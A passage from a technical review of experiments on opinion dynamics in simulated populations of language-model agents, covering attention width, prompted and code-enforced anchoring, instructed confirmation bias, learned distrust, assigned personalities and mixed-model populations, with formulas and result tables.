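Neither experiment produced two opposed camps. In Berjawi and colleagues' discussions, ordinary agents moved towards the only fixed position. Testing for polarisation would require fixed agents on both sides.

### Exposure and influence

All these fits assume something about whose messages affect an agent's opinion. A link in a network shows that one agent can read another's messages, but not that those messages have any effect. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes exposure, the messages that reach an agent, from realised influence, the weight those messages receive in its next opinion.

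In their model, each source has a score equal to an agent's exposure to it times its "social power", which is higher for sources that other influential agents read. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of source j for agent i, its realised influence is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}$$

The parameter β is the width of attention. If three sources score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, those scores are also their weights at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the first source gets 99% of the weight, and at β = 10 each source gets about a third.

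Liu and colleagues prove that if nearly all agents attend to the same source and β is low enough, the group's estimate can be no more accurate than the average of eight independent agents, however large the group is. They also tested groups of 24 agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. Each agent held a different clue, and the agent in the central position was confident but wrong. Widening the agents' attention raised the group's accuracy by 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

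The researchers imposed this attention width by using the formula to choose which messages each agent saw, limiting them to those from the smallest set of peers that together held 90% of the weight. The experiment shows the effect of filtering messages this way, but it does not show that language models narrow their attention by the same rule when they see every message.

In a separate test, agents estimated an unknown number after receiving private signals about it, and some prompts explicitly told them to stay anchored. In these anchored groups, the median fitted weight on peers was 0.25, leaving 0.75 on the opening estimate. Agents discussing contested topics put far less weight on their opening positions, at 0.04. A model has little reason to prefer a particular answer when the unknown number is random, so the result suggests that prompts can produce strong anchoring when the model has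 no default answer that competes with it. The different wording of the prompts in the two studies could also explain the gap.

The distinction changes how to measure homophily when predicting polarisation. Suppose agents see each member of their own camp three times as much as each member of the other, and all sources have equal social power. At β = 0.5, the three-to-one ratio becomes nine to one. In Dandekar and colleagues' two-camp model, the bias at which disagreement near the middle starts to grow then falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A network that looks fairly mixed could therefore polarise under quite mild biased assimilation if agents, or the software that selects their messages, concentrate on the sources the agents already see most.

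The fitted networks show little sign of such concentration. In two cases, Probine and colleagues let each connection have its own weight instead of weighting all of an agent's neighbours equally. This improved the fit to the training runs but helped little or not at all on new ones. For Llama on climate change, the error in the average opinion rose from 0.25 to 0.31. However, the agents read random samples of their neighbours' posts, so no filter favoured any source.

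## Populations told, built or found to disagree

Several explanations often fit the same discussion, so it is hard to estimate how much weight agents give their own views. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by setting the weight themselves, in the prompt or in code, and checking whether the group then behaves as the theory predicts. Other populations split into camps without anyone setting such a weight, and researchers have to find out what separated them.

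### Self-weights set by prompt

Yazici and colleagues told self-confident agents to give their own opinions 80% of the weight and open-minded agents to give theirs 60%, and repeated the instruction after every round. They ran 315 of these discussions with Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight topics. Plain averaging predicts that such agents will agree, and predicts how quickly and at what value. The agents nearly agreed, and at about the predicted speed, but not at the predicted value.

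The standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083 on the scale from 0 to 1, or half a step on the scoring model's seven-point scale. In the Bitcoin discussions, it had started at around 0.4.

The predicted speed comes from the matrix of weights. After the first few rounds, averaging multiplies disagreement each round by about $|\lambda_2|$, the size of the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue. For the earlier pair of agents with self-weights of 0.8, this is the familiar factor of 0.6. The number of rounds it takes to halve the disagreement is therefore

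$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

To test the formula over a wider range, Yazici and colleagues ran 113 more discussions in which the self-confident agents' self-weight varied between 65% and 90%. The measured halving times closely matched the formula. A percentage in a prompt therefore acts much like a self-weight, at least in its effect on how fast a group converges.

Averaging also predicts that the group will settle on a weighted average of its starting opinions, with the most weight on the most central agents. The typical error of this prediction was 0.32, about a third of the scale. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

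A weak pull towards the model default would explain how the speed of convergence can be right and the final value wrong. Suppose that after averaging, every agent also moves 5% of the way to the default. If $|\lambda_2|$ is 0.8, disagreement then halves in 2.5 rounds instead of 3.1, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. But the opening opinions' share of the group's average also shrinks by 5% a round. After 80 rounds it is below 2%, so the group ends up near the default even though averaging does most to bring the agents together.

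In another 108 discussions, Yazici and colleagues kept the descriptions "self-confident" and "open-minded" but removed the percentages. The final standard deviation doubled to 0.165. An agent told only that it is self-confident may take this as a reason to keep its view, whereas one told to put 80% weight on its own view is also being told to put 20% on its neighbours'. The final spread was still far below its opening value, so neither version of the prompt polarised the agents.

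### Instructed confirmation bias

In theory, giving extra weight to one's own opinion cannot drive opinions apart, so prompting agents to do so is a weak test of polarisation. An older experiment, from the 2023 paper *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, asked agents for something closer to biased assimilation. Ten agents built on GPT-3.5 discussed 15 topics with known answers, such as whether global warming is real. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a short post and another read it and reported its view, so each agent updated about ten times. The opinion scale ran from −2 to 2.

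Some agents received no instruction about bias. Others received either a weak instruction to trust information more readily when it agreed with their views than when it contradicted them, or a strong instruction to believe only supporting information and dismiss everything else. The researchers phrased each topic once as a true claim and once as a false one, and stored an agent's past exchanges either in full or as a running summary. The table gives the standard deviation of final opinions, averaged over the topics.

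| Instructed bias | False claim, full history | False claim, summary | True claim, full history | True claim, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| Strong | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 1.65 |

In every column, the spread of opinions is larger when the instruction is stronger, and the study describes this as fragmentation in line with earlier opinion models. Every population started with two agents at each of the five possible opinions, a standard deviation of 1.49. Agents without the instruction lost around half of that spread and agents with the strong instruction kept most of it, so the bias seems to have limited convergence rather than driven the agents apart.

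For false claims, even strongly biased agents ended closer together than they began. For true claims with a full history, the spread of 1.52 is within one standard error of the opening value. Only the last figure, 1.65, is clearly above the opening value, by about four standard errors. This is a small amount of polarisation by the measure used here. The spread would have been 1.70 if one of the two mild agents on each side had moved to its extreme and everyone else had stayed put, and 1.89 if all four mild agents had done so.

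Taken literally, the strong instruction corresponds to a very large b in Dandekar and colleagues' rule, because it gives opposing evidence no weight. Mild agents should then drift to the extreme on their own side as they hear support for it. Instead, the instruction mostly stopped agents from changing their views. An agent that dismisses its opponents and is not moved by its allies behaves as if it had a self-weight of 1. The spread of views across a whole group is not enough to tell whether a model is staying put in this way or drifting to the extreme. Showing a mild agent a series of messages from more extreme allies would distinguish the two.

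Even when told to ignore anything that contradicted them, GPT-3.5 agents moved towards rejecting false claims, so the instruction did not fully override what the model had learned. With a full history, their average opinion of false claims fell from 0 to −0.90 under this strong instruction and to −1.33 without it. Newer models may follow such an instruction more closely, which could produce either more polarisation or less movement.

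### Anchoring enforced in code

Prompting a model to use a particular weight does not guarantee that it will. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* instead stores each agent's opinion as a number and updates it in ordinary code, so the language model does not decide how opinions change. When an agent speaks, the code turns its number into a phrase such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and the model writes a comment to match. A second call to the model scores how far the comment supports the claim, from 0 to 1, and the code uses that score to update every listener's opinion.

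The update works like counting votes. An agent holds α votes for the claim and β against, and its opinion is α/(α + β). It starts with α₀ and β₀, and their sum, κ, sets how stubborn it is. A comment with score e then adds one more vote, split between the two sides:

$$\alpha' = \alpha_0 + 0.7\,(\alpha-\alpha_0) + e, \qquad \beta' = \beta_0 + 0.7\,(\beta-\beta_0) + (1-e)$$

The factor 0.7 makes votes from past comments fade while the opening votes stay. Take an agent that opens at 0.7 with κ = 4, so it has 2.8 votes for and 1.2 against. It hears a comment scored 0.3 and moves to 3.1/5, or 0.62. After a second comment with the same score it is at 0.58, and however many more it hears, it never falls below about 0.52. In the long run, the opening opinion keeps a fixed share of the agent's view:

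$$a = \frac{0.3\,\kappa}{0.3\,\kappa + 1}$$

This is the anchoring strength of the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If past votes never faded, they would eventually outnumber the opening ones and every agent would follow the evidence it had heard. The researchers confirmed this by switching off the fading. Final opinions, which had a variance of 0.053 with fading, then reached almost complete agreement.

The researchers also checked whether an outside observer could recover an agent's stubbornness from the discussion. They took how far each listener's opinion moved and the speaker's true opinion, which the listener never sees, and solved the update equation for κ. Any error must then come from putting the opinion into words and reading it back. The table shows the prescribed and recovered values of κ as anchoring strengths, converted with the formula above.

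| Prescribed κ | Prescribed anchoring | Recovered, GPT-5.4 mini | Recovered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Recovered, Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Strong anchoring changes little when opinions are expressed in language, but weak anchoring looks much weaker than it is. The models tend to exaggerate a speaker's beliefs, so a listener moves further than the speaker's real opinion would justify and appears easier to persuade.

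When 20 agents all heard one another, stubborn camps at the two ends kept their opinions and more flexible agents settled between them, as the classical theory predicts. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicted the final opinions with an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the language model. Agents with almost no anchoring reached consensus, but not always at the opening average of 0.50. GPT-5.4 populations ended at 0.50, Claude populations at 0.15 and Llama populations at 0.01. The agents were discussing whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads, so a default opinion in the models is an unlikely cause of these shifts. The researchers attribute them to the one-sided distortions, described earlier, that arise as models put opinions into words and read them back.

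This is good evidence that anchoring produces persistent disagreement among agents that talk in ordinary language. It is no evidence about biased assimilation, which the design excludes by giving all listeners the same score for a comment, whatever they believe. Listeners therefore cannot discount an argument for contradicting their own views.

### Rejection written into the rules

A simulation's code can also allow agents to move apart. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, 100 agents discussed whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. In each round, every agent heard a neighbour's argument and had to say whether it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. The code then moved the agent's opinion one step towards the neighbour's, one step away, or not at all, on a scale from 0 to 6.

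The researchers programmed repulsion into the study, so a language model's opinion moves a step away after the model rejects an argument. Given the choice, the model might well keep its opinion unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that they tested no version without this rule, so any separation they found could come from the code and not from the models.

The rule could have little effect at the start. One camp opened at 0 and the other at 6, the two ends of the scale, so an agent that rejected an opponent could not move further away. An evenly split population could not polarise, because its opinions were already as far apart as the scale allows. The experiment can only show how much of the opening disagreement lasts.

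Populations built on Gemma 3 4B kept nearly all of their initial disagreement. Half the agents stayed at each end of the scale for 100 rounds, whether they met mostly allies or mostly opponents, so segregation cannot be the reason. These agents either ignored or rejected what they heard, but the two cannot be told apart at the ends of the scale. Llama 3.2 3B populations instead drifted towards the positive side, as described earlier, unless agents met only allies.

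The Gemma agents did change their views once the researchers added a line to the prompt describing their neighbours' opinions. Evenly split populations shifted towards agreement with the claim when most neighbours were opponents, but stayed divided when agents had only allies as neighbours. Here homophily did preserve disagreement, but by controlling which opinions agents were told about. An agent that follows the majority of its neighbours will behave this way even if it doesn't judge arguments by whether they support its view.

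The coded rule can even push agents towards the middle. If an agent at 1 rejects an argument from an ally at 0, it moves away from that ally to 2, which is closer to the other camp. This may partly explain why some Llama agents drifted inwards in the most segregated networks.

### Distrust

Agents need no separate rule for repulsion if they learn whom to distrust. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 100 agents that start with random opinions and split into two hostile camps. The agents are perceptrons, very simple learners that answer yes or no to an issue by weighing its features. Each also keeps updating how much it distrusts every other agent.

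When an agent hears another's answer, it changes both its opinion and its distrust. Let c be its agreement with the answer, positive if it agrees and larger if it is more confident, and let d be its distrust of the speaker, negative if it trusts the speaker. Before scaling for the agent's uncertainty, its opinion moves towards the speaker's answer by

$$F = \bigl(1-2\Phi(d)\bigr)\,\frac{g(c)}{\Phi(c)+\Phi(d)-2\,\Phi(c)\,\Phi(d)}$$

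Here g is the standard normal density and Φ the corresponding cumulative probability. Swapping c and d gives the change in distrust. With both at a strength of 1, the four possible cases are:

| Speaker | Speaker's answer | Movement towards that answer | Change in distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | same as the agent's | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| Trusted | opposite | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Distrusted | same as the agent's | −0.62 | −0.62 |
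| Distrusted | opposite | −0.23 | 0.23 |

An agent moves more when a trusted speaker contradicts it than when one agrees with it, which is the reverse of biased assimilation. The split comes from how agents respond to speakers they distrust, shown in the other half of the table. An agent grows to distrust those who contradict it and then moves away from whatever they say, so early disagreements grow. This is closer to Chen and colleagues' negative weights than to Dandekar and colleagues' rule, except that the agents learn the weights over time.

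Caticha and colleagues also tested whether a language model updates in the same way. In one experiment, the model read six records from a fictional archive and chose which of two invented entities they favoured. It was also told how many of twenty earlier questions another analyst had answered correctly. The researchers measured how much contrary evidence it took to reverse the model's choice, first with the analyst silent and then after the analyst gave a conclusion. In 94.7% of 550 measurements, the analyst's conclusion shifted the model in the direction the formula predicts. A second experiment measured changes in trust, and 86.0% of 712 went in the predicted direction.

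These results make the mechanism plausible for language models, but only in single updates. The populations that split consisted of perceptrons, and Caticha and colleagues name a test with language agents as the next step. The archive experiment also gave the model a good reason to move away, since a sensible reader should move towards the opposite of what a usually wrong analyst concludes. For a population of language models to split, the models would also have to judge others unreliable merely for disagreeing with them, and keep acting on that judgement over many exchanges.

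The split into two camps barely changes the all-pairs measure of disagreement. With random opening opinions, about half of all pairs disagree on any given issue, and about half still do once the population has divided into two equal camps with opposite answers. However, two agents who disagree on one issue now disagree on nearly all of them. Under this report's definition, this is a sorting of existing disagreement rather than polarisation, although most people would call it a divided society.

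Arbitrary labels can determine which camp an agent joins. Caticha and colleagues gave each agent one of two labels unrelated to the issues and made some or all agents perceive messages from agents with the same label as more agreeable than they were. When all agents had this bias at moderate strength, the camps largely matched the labels. When half of them had it at twice that strength, trust divided by label but opinions did not.

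### Personalities and changing networks

Researchers often use prompts that assign personalities to make simulated societies less uniform. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations with 100 agents each, using six language models and six contested political topics. Each agent had a level for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Bin Tareaf changed either the average level of a trait or how much agents differed from one another, and kept the rest of the design fixed.

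Agents read posts from a feed and could follow and unfollow each other. The feed gave each post an interest score that fell with the distance between its author's opinion and the reader's:

$$1 - \frac{|x_{\text{reader}} - x_{\text{author}}|}{6}$$

On the study's scale from −3 to 3, a reader at 2 has an interest score of 1 for an author at 2 and 0.33 for an author at −2, so the platform favours posts by like-minded authors. It also ranks popular and recent posts higher, and further boosts posts by agents the reader follows. The platform sets no rule for how agents judge what they read, so favouring like-minded authors is homophily in exposure, not biased assimilation.

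Societies whose members had more varied personalities showed a wider spread of opinions, but also more interaction across camps. Societies with more uniform personalities were closer to a single echo chamber, where members disagreed little and had little contact with the disagreement that existed. These two results, on spread and on contact, correspond roughly to the all-pairs and connected-pairs measures. Varied personalities could therefore appear to increase or reduce polarisation if a researcher reported only one of the results.

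Raising openness increased polarisation in disagreeable societies but reduced it in agreeable ones. Bin Tareaf found this interaction in more than one model family, although the estimate from the main model is less certain than the others.

Since the feed followed the same formula in every condition, the assigned personalities must have started these differences, in at least two possible ways. An agent told that it is disagreeable may give less weight to opposing posts, which could amount to biased assimilation, or less weight to all posts. It may also follow and unfollow different people, which changes what it reads later. Replaying the same posts to agents with different personalities would hold the network fixed and show how much of the effect comes from how they judge posts. The comparison is also between societies, so one that ends with a wider spread of opinion than another has not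 necessarily become more spread out since it began.

### Populations of different models

Copies of one language model share a default opinion, and in the experiments so far, drift towards this default has closed most of the gaps between agents' opinions. Different models may have different defaults. If so, those defaults should sustain disagreement, just as differing opening opinions do in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

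Suppose two agents each have a self-weight of 0.8 and are anchored, with a strength of 0.2, to defaults of 0.9 and 0.3. They settle near 0.72 and 0.48, whatever opinions they start with. If both had a default of 0.9, they would both end at 0.9.

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) compared uniform and mixed populations of 48 agents. The mixed populations combined Llama 3.1 8B with 14 specialist versions of the same size, further trained in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, mathematics and medicine. Over ten rounds, the agents judged each of 20 medical statements (for example, that a named drug treats asthma) as correct, incorrect or neither.

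In each round, an agent saw its assigned role, the statement and a summary of how many neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure. It did not see its own previous answer, so the prompt gave it no text to favour as its own. It could hold its position only by reaching the same answer again or by finding support among its neighbours. The table shows the share of agents that gave the most common answer.

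| Population | Before discussion | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one role | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| One model, random roles | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Fifteen models, random roles | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Fifteen models, matching roles | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The mixed populations started with 28 to 30% of agents outside the majority and ended with about 12 to 14%, so discussion removed more than half of the dissent. The uniform populations ended with 1 to 3%. Disagreement persisted in the mixed populations, but these averages do not suggest polarisation.

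Assigning roles alone had little effect. When copies of one model received different roles, such as mathematician or storyteller, they changed their answers more but often changed them back. Matching a specialist's role to its training made no detectable difference to agreement. The roles were short labels and the questions were factual, which may be why the roles had less effect than Bin Tareaf's personality profiles did on political topics.

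The copies of one model in the table had almost no disagreement to begin with, so the table alone can't show that a shared default removes it. That evidence comes from Brockers and colleagues and from the fitted networks, where copies assigned opposite opinions mostly moved towards a common position. Together, the results fit the prediction that a shared default closes gaps between opinions and differing defaults keep some open. But they come from different tasks, and no single experiment here assigned the same opposing opinions to both a uniform and a mixed population.

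A more direct way to look for differing defaults is to test whether knowing which model an agent runs on helps predict its answer. Savcisens and colleagues predicted each agent's final answer in the mixed populations from its previous answer and its neighbours' answers. Adding the agent's model and role improved the prediction by only 1.4 to 3.2 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Defaults could still be strong despite this small gain, because an agent's previous answer already reflects its default.

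Some of the remaining dissent may have little to do with beliefs about medicine. Before any discussion, two specialist models marked every statement as correct. Another, trained to imitate human users, chose "neither" for 80% of the statements. Three agents in each mixed population ran on that model. If they kept answering this way, they would account for about 5 of the 12 to 14 percentage points of remaining dissent.

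Mixed defaults could also produce real polarisation if an experimenter assigned the agents' starting opinions. Savcisens and colleagues' agents formed their own first answers, so they began at their defaults and discussion could only bring them closer. If the two agents with defaults of 0.9 and 0.3 were instead assigned opinions of 0.55 and 0.45, they would again settle near 0.72 and 0.48. The gap between them would grow from 0.10 to 0.23, although neither agent gave supporting evidence any extra weight.
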